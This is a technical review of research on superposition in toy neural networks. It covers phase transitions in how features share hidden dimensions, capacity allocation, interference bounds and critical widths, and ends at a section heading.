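Elhage and colleagues applied the loss test to their five features in two dimensions. The arrangement changes from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs once the fifth feature is about 2.5 times as rare as the other four.

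Before that point, changing the fifth feature's density only deforms the pentagon. The other four features move away from the fifth as it becomes denser and toward it as it becomes sparser. The fifth feature's two neighbors are 144° apart in a regular pentagon, and this angle shrinks smoothly as the fifth feature becomes sparser.

At the collapse, the four common features abruptly form two pairs at right angles, like the corners of a square, and the fifth feature's column drops to zero. Each of the four then has a capacity of 1/2, and the fifth has none.

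A rough calculation shows why the loss curves cross at an angle. If the square's two pairs have columns of length 1 and no bias, their collisions add 2p²/3 to the loss, or about 0.0017 at p = 0.05. Ignoring a feature of density q adds q/3 − q²/4, or about 0.0066 at q = 0.02, where the fifth feature is 2.5 times as rare as the others. The square's total loss is about 0.0082, and four fifths of it comes from the missing feature. As q rises, this loss grows by about 0.32 per unit of q. The pentagon's loss grows more slowly because the pentagon stores the fifth feature, so a rise in q only adds interference.

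The lowest loss therefore has a kink at the crossing, which Elhage and colleagues took as direct confirmation of a first-order change. They also warned that models with two hidden dimensions are much harder to train than models with three. Averaging all their runs would have mixed pentagons with squares and made the collapse look gradual.

### Plateaus with 400 features

Elhage and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test whether such jumps also occur when many features compete. They trained networks with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 hidden dimensions, and varied the sparsity. They estimated the number of stored features by summing the squared lengths of the columns of W, since a stored feature contributes about 1 and an ignored feature about 0. Dividing 30 by this number gives the average number of dimensions per feature.

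This average stayed near 1 or near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. It would have fallen smoothly if features had crowded together gradually as the data became sparser. Antipodal pairs account for the plateau at 1/2.

The plateau at 1 is harder to interpret. In fully dense data, the directions of individual features have no special status, and the network can store any 30 independent combinations of features equally well. The squared lengths add up to 30 whether 30 features have dedicated dimensions or all 400 features have columns with an average squared length of 0.075. Elhage and colleagues saw no cluster of features at a capacity of 1, which they attribute to this lack of special directions.

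Individual features did cluster at other capacities, each of which corresponds to a simple shape:

| Capacity | Shape | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 |

In a regular shape, each feature's capacity is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Less regular shapes split into smaller ones at right angles to each other. For example, five points that repel each other on a sphere form a triangle around the equator and a pair at the poles. Elhage and colleagues found the triangle's features at 2/3 and the pair's at 1/2, with no cluster at the average of 3/5. The five capacities add up to three, the number of dimensions.

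"Toy Models of Superposition" compares the geometric arrangements that features form in superposition to the many crystal forms of ice. The region of a phase diagram marked "superposition" can therefore contain further boundaries, which a diagram that only distinguishes ignored, shared and dedicated features doesn't show.

A smooth average can also hide jumps by single features. Thirty dimensions filled with antipodal pairs store 60 features. Replacing two of the pairs with a pentagon stores one more, so the average number of dimensions per feature falls from 0.500 to 0.492. After 15 replacements, every plane holds a pentagon and the average is 0.4. A curve through those 15 steps would look nearly smooth, even though each replacement abruptly changes how the features involved are arranged. The continuous transition that Guo and colleagues report with 10,000 features is also in a network-wide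 quantity, the fraction of features stored.

The clusters are cleaner in some networks than in others. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, reported in a comment published with it that cleaner shapes often appear when more features have to share the dimensions, especially in very sparse data. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) later repeated the experiment with fewer features per dimension, 160 in 20, and found capacities spread out at sparsities from 0.6 to 0.9, which fits their report.

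### Capacity as a budget

The pentagon and the plateaus show that jumps happen. Scherlis and colleagues worked out when a change should be a jump and when it should be gradual by asking how the best weights divide the capacity budget. They assume that extra capacity never raises the loss and that each possible division of the budget corresponds to some weight matrix.

The marginal gain of a feature is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature receives more capacity. If two features share dimensions and one has a higher marginal gain, moving a little capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. So at the optimum, all features with capacities strictly between 0 and 1 have the same marginal gain. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal gain at zero capacity is below this shared value, and a whole dimension if its marginal gain at a capacity of 1 is above it.

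Sharing capacity between features is stable when returns diminish, because each feature gains less from extra capacity as it gets more, so the gains even out. When returns increase, a feature with slightly more capacity than another also gains more from the next increment, so the best allocation is all or nothing. A small change in importance can then move a feature directly from no capacity to a full dimension.

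Scherlis and colleagues calculated the gains using their quadratic model, which adds a bias to the sum of its squared hidden values. Its target is y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i and the features xᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The result depends on the features' kurtosis, defined for mean-zero features as

k = E[x⁴] / (E[x²])²,

where E is the average over inputs. A normal distribution has k = 3. Features that are active with probability p, and are then uniform over an interval centered on zero, have k = 9/(5p). Sparser features have higher kurtosis because their rare active values are large compared with their typical size.

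With the best bias, the expected loss is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where nᵢ is the squared length of column i. The first sum penalizes storing a feature at the wrong strength. The second penalizes products of different features, which appear in the output but not in the target. High kurtosis makes the first sum weigh more, so the network can tolerate more overlap in exchange for storing more features.

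The definition of capacity turns the overlaps of feature i with all the others into nᵢ²/Cᵢ − nᵢ². The loss is then a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, and its derivative gives a marginal gain of 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)². With the best column length for a given capacity,

nᵢ/Cᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2).

This ratio is (k − 1)vᵢ/2 at zero capacity and vᵢ at a capacity of 1. Returns diminish when k is above 3, because the first value is then larger, and increase when k is below 3. At p = 0.1, for instance, k is 18, and the first bit of capacity is worth about 72 times as much as the last. At p = 0.9, k is 2, and the last bit is worth four times as much as the first.

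### From a jump to a gradual change

The phase diagram follows from giving one feature a relative importance V and the other N − 1 features an importance of 1, in a network with D dimensions. For k above 3, the optimum ignores the first feature when

V ≤ 2(N − 1) / ((k − 3)D + 2(N − 1))

and gives it a dedicated dimension when

V ≥ (k − 1)(N − 1) / ((k − 3)(D − 1) + 2(N − 1)).

With six features, three dimensions and a density of 0.1, these limits are 10/55 ≈ 0.18 and 85/40 ≈ 2.1. The feature's capacity rises steadily between them, from 0.21 at V = 0.5 to 0.50 at V = 1 and 0.95 at V = 2.

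| Density p | Kurtosis k | Ignored up to V = | Dedicated from V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |

The limits meet at k = 3, where p = 0.6. In denser data, the feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as V passes 1, whereas in sparser data it takes every value in between.

The slope of the loss confirms the difference. For k below 3, six features in three dimensions have a loss of (k − 1)(V² + 2) when V is below 1 and 3(k − 1) when V is above 1, so the loss has a kink at V = 1, where its slope drops from 2(k − 1) to zero. For k above 3, the slope is 2(k − 1)(V − n₁), where n₁ is the squared length of the first feature's column. Since n₁ grows continuously from 0 to V across the shared region, the slope doesn't jump at either edge.

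The line of jumps ends at the critical point, k = 3 and V = 1. There the loss simplifies to 2Σᵢ(1 − Cᵢ), which depends only on the total capacity, so every division of the full budget gives the same loss. Training runs at this point could stop with the first feature at any capacity from 0 to 1, and their average would look blurred even if every run reached the minimum loss.

Scherlis and colleagues note that the model resembles a physical system in which a line of first-order transitions gives way to a continuous one. They also list differences: the slope of the marginal gain, the quantity they suggest tracking, changes abruptly at the edges of the shared region, and it is unclear whether the model has anything like the critical exponents that describe physical systems near such a point.

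A coarse grid could easily miss the gradual change near the critical point. For example, if an importance axis runs from 0.1 to 10 in 20 equal logarithmic steps, each step multiplies the importance by 1.26. At p = 0.5, the shared region extends from 0.85 to 1.16, so only one or two grid points fall inside it, and the trained networks would seem to change abruptly.

The critical density of 0.6 is close to the triple point of 4/7 ≈ 0.57 in the phase diagram derived for two features in one dimension, but no derivation connects the two numbers. The kurtosis threshold assumes centered features, as Shi and colleagues note, but the features in the original toy model are never negative.

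The ReLU and quadratic models seem to have their sharp boundaries at opposite ends of the density scale. In the ReLU model with two features and one dimension, the best weights must jump wherever ignoring the second feature is still a local minimum at the point where sharing the dimension becomes better. This part of the boundary is at importances below about 0.47 and densities below about 0.43. In denser data, the second feature's weight can grow gradually from zero. In the quadratic model, the change is a jump in dense data and gradual in sparse data.

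### What the trained networks did

Scherlis and colleagues compared the derived and trained diagrams for six features in three dimensions. In both diagrams, when the data is dense, the feature changes sharply from being ignored to having a dedicated dimension. When the data is sparser, both have a region where the feature shares dimensions, and it enters and leaves that region gradually. The calculation predicts gradual change without any averaging, so the gradual colors in the trained diagram are less likely to come from averaging runs that jump at different places.

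They then replaced the quadratic function in their own model with ReLU and with GeLU, in both the network and the target. The trained diagrams kept the same general shape for all three functions. The change was sharp at mild sparsity, and smoother at high sparsity, where it passed through a shared region. For this model, they plotted only the case of six features in three dimensions, because six features in five dimensions looked similar.

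In the model of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, the capacity of the varied feature stayed close to 1/2 across a large region of the diagram instead of rising steadily. The diagram also changed much more with the number of dimensions.

The ReLU can't be the whole explanation for the sticking, since the other model changed smoothly with a ReLU too. The models also differ in their outputs. Scherlis and colleagues' model adds everything up into one number, while Elhage and colleagues' model has to reproduce each feature separately.

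### Why capacity sticks near one half

Scherlis and colleagues begin their explanation with networks that use their whole capacity budget. They proved that the weights of such a network must split the features into blocks. Features in different blocks are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Within a block, the capacities add up to the block's number of dimensions, and each feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its column in the weight matrix.

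Trained networks nearly meet the condition for this proof. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, trained 3,200 networks of the original ReLU type with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 hidden dimensions. Total capacity was close to the number of hidden dimensions throughout, but fell slightly short when the data was very sparse. They also proved, using a different argument, that features must form separate blocks when total capacity equals the number of hidden dimensions.

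Fixed fractions such as 1/2 and 2/5 require small blocks whose columns have equal lengths. Scherlis and colleagues showed that one large block can instead divide its capacity among its features in any proportion, as long as no feature gets more than 1.

In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large block. The loss is lowest when nᵢ/Cᵢ is the same for all of them, so a less important feature gets less capacity and a shorter column. The block can therefore adjust smoothly as the importance of one feature changes.

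In the ReLU model, a stored feature needs a column length near 1 to be reproduced at full strength, even if its importance is low. A large block with unequal capacities would store some features too weakly or others too strongly. Small blocks avoid this because the network can scale each one separately. Scherlis and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason for the small blocks, but they do not prove that the ReLU model must favor them.

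The antipodal pair shows how strong the effect is. When only one of its features is active, a column of length 1 reproduces that feature exactly, whatever its importance. Importance affects the best lengths only through collisions, which happen with probability p². Changing a column's length causes errors whenever its feature is active alone, which is much more common in sparse data. Expanding the pair's loss around lengths of 1 gives, for a second feature of importance I at low density,

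C ≈ 1/2 + p(I − 1/I)/32.

In the ReLU model at p = 0.1, raising I from 1/4 to 4 increases the capacity only from about 0.49 to 0.51. In the quadratic model with six features in three dimensions, raising V from 1/2 to 2 at the same density increases it from 0.21 to 0.95. The two ranges are comparable because the loss from ignoring a feature is proportional to I in the ReLU model and to V² in the quadratic model.

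By this approximation, the capacity at a density of 0.1 stays between 0.47 and 0.53 from I ≈ 0.10 to I ≈ 9.7. Scherlis and colleagues drew contours at these two levels around the large region near 1/2. A trained network with exactly optimal weights can therefore still show a broad plateau. The capacity can change abruptly at the plateau's edges, because the network has to break up a pair of features and rearrange others.

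### Why the shared region is wider

Scherlis and colleagues found a wider shared region in the ReLU model than in their own quadratic model. In their model, the upper limit on V approaches (N − 1)/(D − 1) as the data become sparser. For six features in three dimensions, this is 2.5. A feature more important than that gets a dedicated dimension however sparse the data are.

In the ReLU model, the same six features can form three antipodal pairs. The alternative is to give the important feature its own dimension, arrange four of the others in two pairs and ignore the last one. With columns of length 1 and the mean as the bias of the ignored feature, this arrangement has a higher loss than three pairs as long as

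(1 + I)p²/6 < p/3 − p²/4,

or I < 2/p − 5/2. Three pairs therefore remain better up to an importance of 17.5 at a density of 0.1, and up to about 200 at a density of 0.01.

The other five features could also form a pentagon, which would lower these limits. But five features in a plane produce errors even when only one is active, so the pentagon's loss is also proportional to p when the data is very sparse. Collisions in the important feature's pair add only Ip²/6 to the loss on that feature's output. The importance at which a dedicated dimension becomes worthwhile therefore still grows roughly as 1/p.

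With six features in five dimensions, only one pair has to share a dimension. Pairing two of the less important features gives a loss of p²/3, and putting the important feature in the pair instead gives (1 + I)p²/6. These losses are equal at I = 1 whatever the density, so a more important feature should always have a dedicated dimension if the data are sparse enough for sharing. This agrees with the trained networks, in which a very important feature didn't share. It also means that the feature's capacity should jump from 1/2 to 1 as its importance passes that of the others.

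Part of the difference in width may come from how the two models define importance. Measured in V², the quadratic model's shared region at p = 0.1 runs from about 0.03 to 4.5, compared with 0.18 to 2.1 in V. For the ReLU model, comparing candidates gives a region from I ≈ 0.06 up to 17.5, or somewhat less if the other features form a pentagon. On this common scale, the ReLU model's extra width is all at high importance, where freeing a whole dimension for one feature would force the network to break up its pairs.

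## Do the predicted boundaries hold with thousands of features?

With 10,000 features, theorists can't compare arrangements one by one, so they describe a large network by a few averages, such as how many features it stores and how strongly they interfere. Guo and colleagues predicted a phase boundary this way, then trained the ReLU model on both sides of it. Their networks had 1,000 to 65,536 features, with 10,000 in the main results.

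All features have equal importance and, in the basic experiments, equal density. Active values are uniform between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. This doesn't move the boundary, because doubling every input doubles the best biases, quadruples the loss and leaves the best weights unchanged. The experiments vary the width m (the number of hidden dimensions) and the mean number of active features, Ē = np. With n = 10,000 features, Ē = 50 means a density p of 0.005.

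### Two groups of identical features

At small widths, the trained networks split the features into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguishes one feature from another. The columns of W in one group all have nearly the same length, of order 1, and those in the other have lengths near zero. As the width m grows, more features join the first group, until it contains them all. Guo and colleagues define the critical width m* as the smallest width at which the lengths form a single cluster.

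They count the stored features with the formula

r = (Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖⁴,

which equals k when k columns share one length and the rest are zero. The continuous transition is in the fraction r/n, which reaches 1 at the critical width.

Networks below the critical width also use superposition. At every width, they store more features than they have dimensions, and the number of features per dimension peaks near the transition.

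### The least possible interference

The prediction relies on a lower limit on interference. Suppose that r columns of length 1 share m dimensions. The m eigenvalues of WWᵀ then add up to r, so their squares add up to at least r²/m, with equality only if all the eigenvalues are the same. The sum of their squares also equals the sum of all squared overlaps between columns, including each column's overlap of 1 with itself. Subtracting those r self-overlaps and dividing by the r(r − 1) remaining terms gives

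mean squared overlap ≥ (r − m) / (m(r − 1)).

This is the Welch bound, named after Lloyd Welch, who published bounds of this kind in 1974. It equals 1 for two features in one dimension (an antipodal pair) and 1/4 for three in a plane (an equilateral triangle). When r is much larger than m, it is close to 1/m. Arrangements that reach it are called tight frames, and they give every feature the same capacity, m/r.

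Guo and colleagues assume that the stored features reach the bound. They checked this in a variant of the model that forces all columns to have the same length, and the trained networks reached the bound at every setting they tested.

Reaching the bound isn't very impressive, because random directions nearly reach it too. Their mean squared overlap is 1/m, which for 10,000 features in 350 dimensions is only about 4% above the bound. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) make the same point in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* about networks with the best possible linear readout. They found that random directions came within 0.05% of the bound, and argue that being close to it is therefore no evidence that training found an efficient arrangement.

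They also trained 400 small networks. Those trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times as much interference as the bound, while those trained on the fourth power of the error stayed within about 0.02% of it. Their measure divides interference by a feature's own signal, so a few nearly ignored features can raise it greatly. The bound is therefore a sensible assumption for the group of stored features, but not for a whole network that ignores some features.

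### From interference to a critical width

Guo and colleagues idealize a network as having r stored features, which share one column length and one bias, and n − r ignored features, whose columns are zero. Let μ be the mean of an active value, σ² its variance and q = μ² + σ² its mean square. As in the small diagrams, an ignored feature adds its variance, pq − p²μ², to the loss. In sparse data this is nearly pq.

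On average, about rp of the stored features are active at once. Each adds interference equal to its value times an overlap, so at the Welch bound the total has a variance of about

rp · q · (r − m)/(m(r − 1)) ≈ rpq/m.

Guo and colleagues treat the total as a Gaussian random variable with mean zero because it is a sum of many small contributions.

As in the small networks, a negative bias suppresses interference on inactive features but also lowers the outputs of active ones. Longer columns can correct the average active output, but they can't correct weak and strong values at the same time, so an error proportional to σ² remains.

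Sparser data have more inactive outputs to suppress for each active one, so they need a more negative bias relative to the interference. The best bias is about √(2 log(1/p)) standard deviations of the interference below zero, where log is the natural logarithm. If the interference is weak, each stored feature then adds about

2σ²p²r log(1/p) / m

to the loss. The average loss over all n features is

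L(r) = (r/n) · 2σ²p²r log(1/p)/m + (1 − r/n) · pq.

The first term grows with r², because an additional stored feature both suffers interference and causes it for all the others. The second term falls in proportion to r. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = mq / (4σ²p log(1/p)),

with a maximum of n. For uniform values that start at zero, q = 4σ², so r reaches n at

m* = np log(1/p) = Ē log(n/Ē).

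For n = 10,000 and Ē = 50, the critical width is 50 × log(200) ≈ 265. The formula gives the following optima at other widths.

| Width m | Share of features stored | Loss, relative to storing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 25% | 0.88 |
| 132 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 199 | 75% | 0.62 |
| 265 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 530 | 100% | 0.25 |

At a width of 132, storing every feature would give the same loss as storing none, but storing half of them is better than either. The critical width is twice that because the last features added also increase the interference on all the others.

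In this approximation, the loss falls linearly up to the critical width and in proportion to 1/m beyond it. The two parts have the same slope where they meet, so the loss has no kink like the one where the pentagon collapses.

The bend in the loss curve is not good evidence of the transition either, because models without a transition show much the same bend as the full model. Guo and colleagues trained two such models, both restricted so that they cannot leave features out. One is the equal-length variant. The other keeps random directions fixed and trains only a shared length and a shared bias. The evidence that some features are ignored comes instead from the two clusters of column lengths.

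### 265 or 350?

Guo and colleagues use only widths of 350 and above when they compare fully represented networks at n = 10,000 and Ē = 50. That minimum is about a third higher than the 265 from the formula.

The formula assumes weak interference, but at a width of 265 with all features stored, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the average active value. Minimizing the loss numerically, still assuming Gaussian interference but not weak interference, gives a boundary at a width of roughly 350. Guo and colleagues use this numerical version to draw the predicted boundaries in their diagrams.

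The close match at 350 is not a precise confirmation, because Guo and colleagues say they extract only the trend of the critical width and do not locate the critical point precisely. The trend agrees with the theory, because the boundaries for different values of Ē line up when the widths are divided by Ē log(n/Ē). This supports the predicted scaling but is a much weaker test of the boundary's exact position.

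The simple formula also predicts that partly represented networks store the same number of features per dimension whatever their width, about 38 in this example. In the trained networks, that number changes with the width. Guo and colleagues explain that a constant ratio requires log(n/Ē) to be much larger than 1, which their experiments could not achieve. In this example, log(n/Ē) is only 5.3, even though there are 200 times as many features as active ones.

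### Where the predictions miss

Once all features are stored, the trained networks have a slightly lower loss than even the numerical version predicts. Guo and colleagues used the equal-length model to trace this difference to the shape of the interference distribution. Networks in that model already reach the Welch bound, so training can't reduce the variance of the interference, but it can make large positive values rarer and large negative values more common. This lowers the loss because the ReLU removes the negative values. An antipodal pair is the extreme case, because all its interference is negative.

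They tested this explanation by replacing the Gaussian distribution with one rebuilt from the trained networks' overlaps. The predicted loss then matched the trained networks' loss. The Gaussian version overestimates the loss from storing features, so it probably also places the boundary at a width that is slightly too large.

The skew weakens as m/n falls, so Guo and colleagues expect the error to vanish in the limit of many features and very sparse data. Their evidence for this limit is less direct, because they fitted curves to the losses at increasing n and extrapolated to infinity. Where a fit failed, they used the lowest measured loss as an upper bound.

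A more serious failure concerns how much active values vary. For a general distribution, the simple formula is

m* = (4σ²/q) · Ē log(n/Ē),

so the critical width should grow with the variance σ². In trained networks with n = 10,000 and Ē = 16, it shrinks. The numerical version of the theory gets the direction right. The formula fails most obviously when σ² is zero and every active feature has the same value. Longer columns can then fully correct the damage done by the bias, so the only error that the formula includes disappears and the critical width becomes zero. In reality, interference still disturbs the outputs of active features.

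The biases of ignored features also differ from the optimum, which is the feature's mean value, here 0.005. Training usually leaves these biases negative, so the feature's output is zero for every input and the bias gets no gradient to correct it. This adds only about 0.4% to the loss from an ignored feature, so the bias matters far less here than in the dense part of the two-feature diagram.

### When some features are more common

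Guo and colleagues then made some features more common than others by setting the density of feature i proportional to i^(−ε), so a larger ε makes the densities more unequal. Trained networks store the common features first. A larger ε lowers the loss. It also raises the critical width, because the rarest features are worth storing only in wider networks. The numerical theory, adapted to store features in order of frequency, captures the boundary's trend.

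That theory treats all stored features alike, so its formula for wide networks depends only on their average density and does not predict the fall in loss. Guo and colleagues added a correction that lets each feature's share of the dimensions, column length and bias depend on its density. The correction predicts that more common features have a larger share of the dimensions, shorter columns and a less negative bias. In networks trained at ε = 0.2, all three shifted in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted.

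The correction assumes that every feature's density is close to the average. At ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the most common feature is already about five times as dense as the average, so Guo and colleagues did not expect the sizes to be right.

The boundary disappears when feature densities are very unequal. At ε = 2, column lengths vary continuously even in narrow networks, and no gap separates stored features from ignored ones. Guo and colleagues estimate that the transition remains well defined up to an ε of about 1. They used Ē = 1 to explore this range because, with more active features, the most common ones would need densities above 1. The theory is for Ē much larger than 1, so this limit on ε is a rough observation from outside the range where the theory applies.

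The boundary also moves when features tend to occur together. Guo and colleagues kept the mean number of active features at 20 and made the number vary more between inputs. The critical width rose, as the numerical theory predicts.

### How thoroughly the runs test the theory

Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten seeds. The spread in the loss and in the fraction of stored features was too small to see in their plots, so they used a single seed for most of the other settings. A small spread is expected when each run averages over 10,000 features, but all the seeds used the same kind of initialization. Every network began with columns of length 1 in random directions and biases of zero, so all features were represented at the start, and networks below the critical width had to lose some during training. Runs that start with most columns near zero would show whether the boundary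 is in the same place when networks have to gain features instead.

The training objective can also determine which kind of representation a network learns. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) changed the objective by varying weight decay, a term that normally shrinks the weights during training. A weight decay of 0.1 produced weak superposition, in which the loss comes from features the network leaves out. A value of −1, which makes the weights grow, produced strong superposition, in which almost no loss comes from missing features. In strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, so their critical width applies to networks that minimize reconstruction error alone.

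### Networks that treat every feature alike

An earlier theory of large networks has no group of ignored features. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, studied equally important, equally sparse features in a model that compresses and expands the input with separate matrices. They trained networks with up to 8,192 features and examined the product of the two matrices. Its diagonal entries carry each feature's own signal, and its other entries carry interference.

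As the networks grew, the diagonal entries became nearly equal to one another, as did the biases and the amount of interference on each output. For example, one network with 512 features at a density of 0.045 had diagonal entries of 1.29 ± 0.01 and biases of −0.18 ± 0.01. The interference also became closer to Gaussian, which supports the later theory's assumption that it is Gaussian.

If all features are alike, the loss depends on only three numbers: the signal strength, the bias and the variance of the interference. Cowsik and colleagues proved that with a signal strength of 1, the variance is at least

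(p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1).

The first factor is the variance of a single feature. The second comes from an argument very similar to the one behind the Welch bound, extended to separate matrices.

They then built weights by hand that reach this minimum, using a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to each other. They selected m of its rows, combined them into a matrix of the right rank, and tuned only the signal strength and the bias. A plot of the resulting matrix looks like a Persian rug, unlike the noisy weights of a trained network. Yet the hand-built weights gave essentially the same loss as trained networks across a range of widths. This is strong evidence that the individual weights hardly matter as long as these averages are right.

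The theory predicts a loss of order p when m/n is much smaller than p, and of order p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors, when m/n is much larger. Guo and colleagues find matching behavior on the two sides of their transition. But in narrow networks, below the critical width, they find two distinct groups of features, whereas Cowsik and colleagues report that features become more alike with size everywhere in their diagrams.

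The matching loss curves can't easily settle this. In the numerical version of Guo and colleagues' theory, at half the critical width for n = 10,000 and Ē = 50, storing every feature gives a loss only about 9% higher than storing half of them. In this case, the theory predicts partial representation only below m/n ≈ 0.035, while the curve runs from 0 to 1. Differences in training may also contribute, since Cowsik and colleagues ended each run as soon as its average loss over 100 batches stopped falling. Counting the stored features in both models after equally long training would be a direct test.

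In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove limits that hold for every possible W, without assuming that features are alike. To make this feasible, they replace the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube, drop the bias and use features that are equally likely to be positive or negative. For the cube, the best achievable reduction in loss is proportional to pm³ when p is below about 1/m³ and n is larger than m³. Without superposition, it is proportional only to pm.

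Their numerical optimization with 6,000 features and widths of 10 and 15 agreed with this growth when the data was very sparse. In denser data, the gap between the proved upper and lower limits widens, and the results did not show which limit the optimum follows. These findings confirm a large benefit from superposition but don't locate a boundary between stored and ignored features.

### Recovering which features are active

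The expression Ē log(n/Ē) also appears in compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. There it is the approximate number of random measurements needed to recover a signal with Ē active entries out of n. Recovering every feature is different from minimizing loss, because a network that could decode all its features might still have a lower loss if it ignored some.

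*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies the decoding question for the ReLU model. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network succeeds if exactly the active features have positive outputs. For suitable tight frames, the paper proves that the network succeeds with high probability when the average number of active features is well below m/log n. The network can succeed on every possible input only if the number of active features is limited to about √m.

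In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7, the smallest size the Welch bound allows. In the worst case, k active features give an inactive output k/7 of false signal, while interference reduces an active output to 1 − (k − 1)/7. A single threshold can then separate active from inactive outputs only if k is at most 3. But they also show an input with six active features that the same network decodes correctly, because some of the positive and negative overlaps cancel.

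The proof supports the general scaling, but its constants are too conservative to check the boundary near 350. For 10,000 features with an average of 50 active, it guarantees 99% success only at widths of about 6,700 or more, even if all overlaps are as small as possible. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained no networks, but they note that the weights and biases in their proofs resemble those in earlier experiments, with small overlaps and similar negative biases for all features.

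### A threshold that training matched closely

*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a closer numerical match in a different model. Each hidden unit outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, +1 or −1, and a linear layer reconstructs the input from these signs. Kögler and colleagues had seen trained networks reach two kinds of solution, so they calculated the loss of each, much as in the small derived diagrams.

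In one solution, each hidden unit records the sign of a single feature. In the other, the weights form a random rotation, so every unit mixes all the features. If c is the number of hidden units per feature, and features have mean 0 and variance 1, the losses per feature are

1 − c(E|x|)² for separate features, and 1 − 2c/π for the rotation,

where E|x| is the average size of a feature. The rotation's loss is exact only in the limit of many features.

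Suppose a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise equals 1/√p or −1/√p. Then E|x| = √p, and the losses cross at p = 2/π ≈ 0.64. Separate features have the lower loss when p is above this value, and the rotation has the lower loss when p is below it. A unit that records one feature must output +1 or −1 even when that feature is zero, so it produces many false signals when the data are sparse.

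Kögler and colleagues trained networks with 200 features and 200 hidden units. The final losses followed the lower of the two predicted curves, and the weights switched from a random rotation to separate features at the predicted density. The switch also matched the theory for another distribution, a sparse mixture of Gaussians, in networks with 100 features. Adding a nonlinear function after the linear layer moved the predicted threshold to about 0.67, and the training results matched this prediction.

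The boundary can disappear, depending on the distribution of the active values. If they are Gaussian, E|x| is √(2p/π), which never exceeds the critical value of √(2/π), so separate features never have the lower loss. Kögler and colleagues proved that in this case, with many features and fewer hidden units than features, a form of gradient descent follows almost the same path as it would on data with no zeros, so the trained network makes no use of the sparsity.

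They have not proved that training always finds the better solution for the two-valued features. At a density of 0.8, the loss falls quickly to the rotation's value of 0.36, stays there for a while, and then drops to 0.20 as the weights separate the features. Closer to the threshold, the network takes longer to leave this plateau. A run that ends too early would look like a rotation, even at densities where separate features have the lower loss.

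## How much does the outcome depend on the starting weights?

Two runs on the same data can end in different arrangements of features, because each starts from its own random weights and only moves downhill in loss. Two groups studied this in the original ReLU network with six equally important features and two hidden dimensions. They compared arrangements at one or several sparsities but never varied importance, so their results cover a single line through a phase diagram. With two hidden dimensions, one can draw every arrangement as six arrows in a plane.

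### Where the network can come to rest

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact loss for the limit of very sparse data, where each input has exactly one active feature, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This loss is the L₁ term of the earlier expansion by number of active features, divided by the number of features n.

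Take a stored feature with a column of length ℓ and a bias b between −ℓ² and 0. The error in reproducing it contributes

(1 − ℓ²)² − 3(1 − ℓ²)b + 3b² + b³/ℓ⁴ + b³/ℓ²

to a sum. Interference on its output adds (g + b)³/g for every other feature whose overlap g with it is larger than −b. A feature whose output is always zero contributes 1. Dividing the whole sum by 3n gives the loss.

In a regular pentagon with columns of length 1 and no biases, each stored feature contributes 0.19, all of it from its two neighbors. The best pentagon has columns of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28, which cuts the contribution to 0.047.

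Chen and colleagues used the formula to look for critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Gradient descent slows down near such a point and may stop there. They call a polygon with k corners a k-gon, and they proved that regular k-gons with four to eight corners are critical points. The 4-gon is a square made of two antipodal pairs. Features that are not corners have columns that are zero or too short to affect any output.

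Each polygon has variants that differ in their biases. A left-out feature with a negative bias always has an output of zero. Its bias can instead equal the feature's mean, here 1/12, which lowers the loss slightly. A corner of the square can also be dead, meaning its bias is negative enough to make its output zero for every input, whatever the direction of its column. For six features, Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of critical points. The losses below come from their formula, and left-out features have zero output unless the table lists their bias as the mean.

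| Arrangement | Features stored | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square with two dead corners | 2 | 0.222 |
| Square with one dead corner | 3 | 0.167 |
| Square | 4 | 0.111 |
| Square, one left-out feature at its mean | 4 | 0.104 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon, left-out feature at its mean | 5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 |

### What decided where training ended

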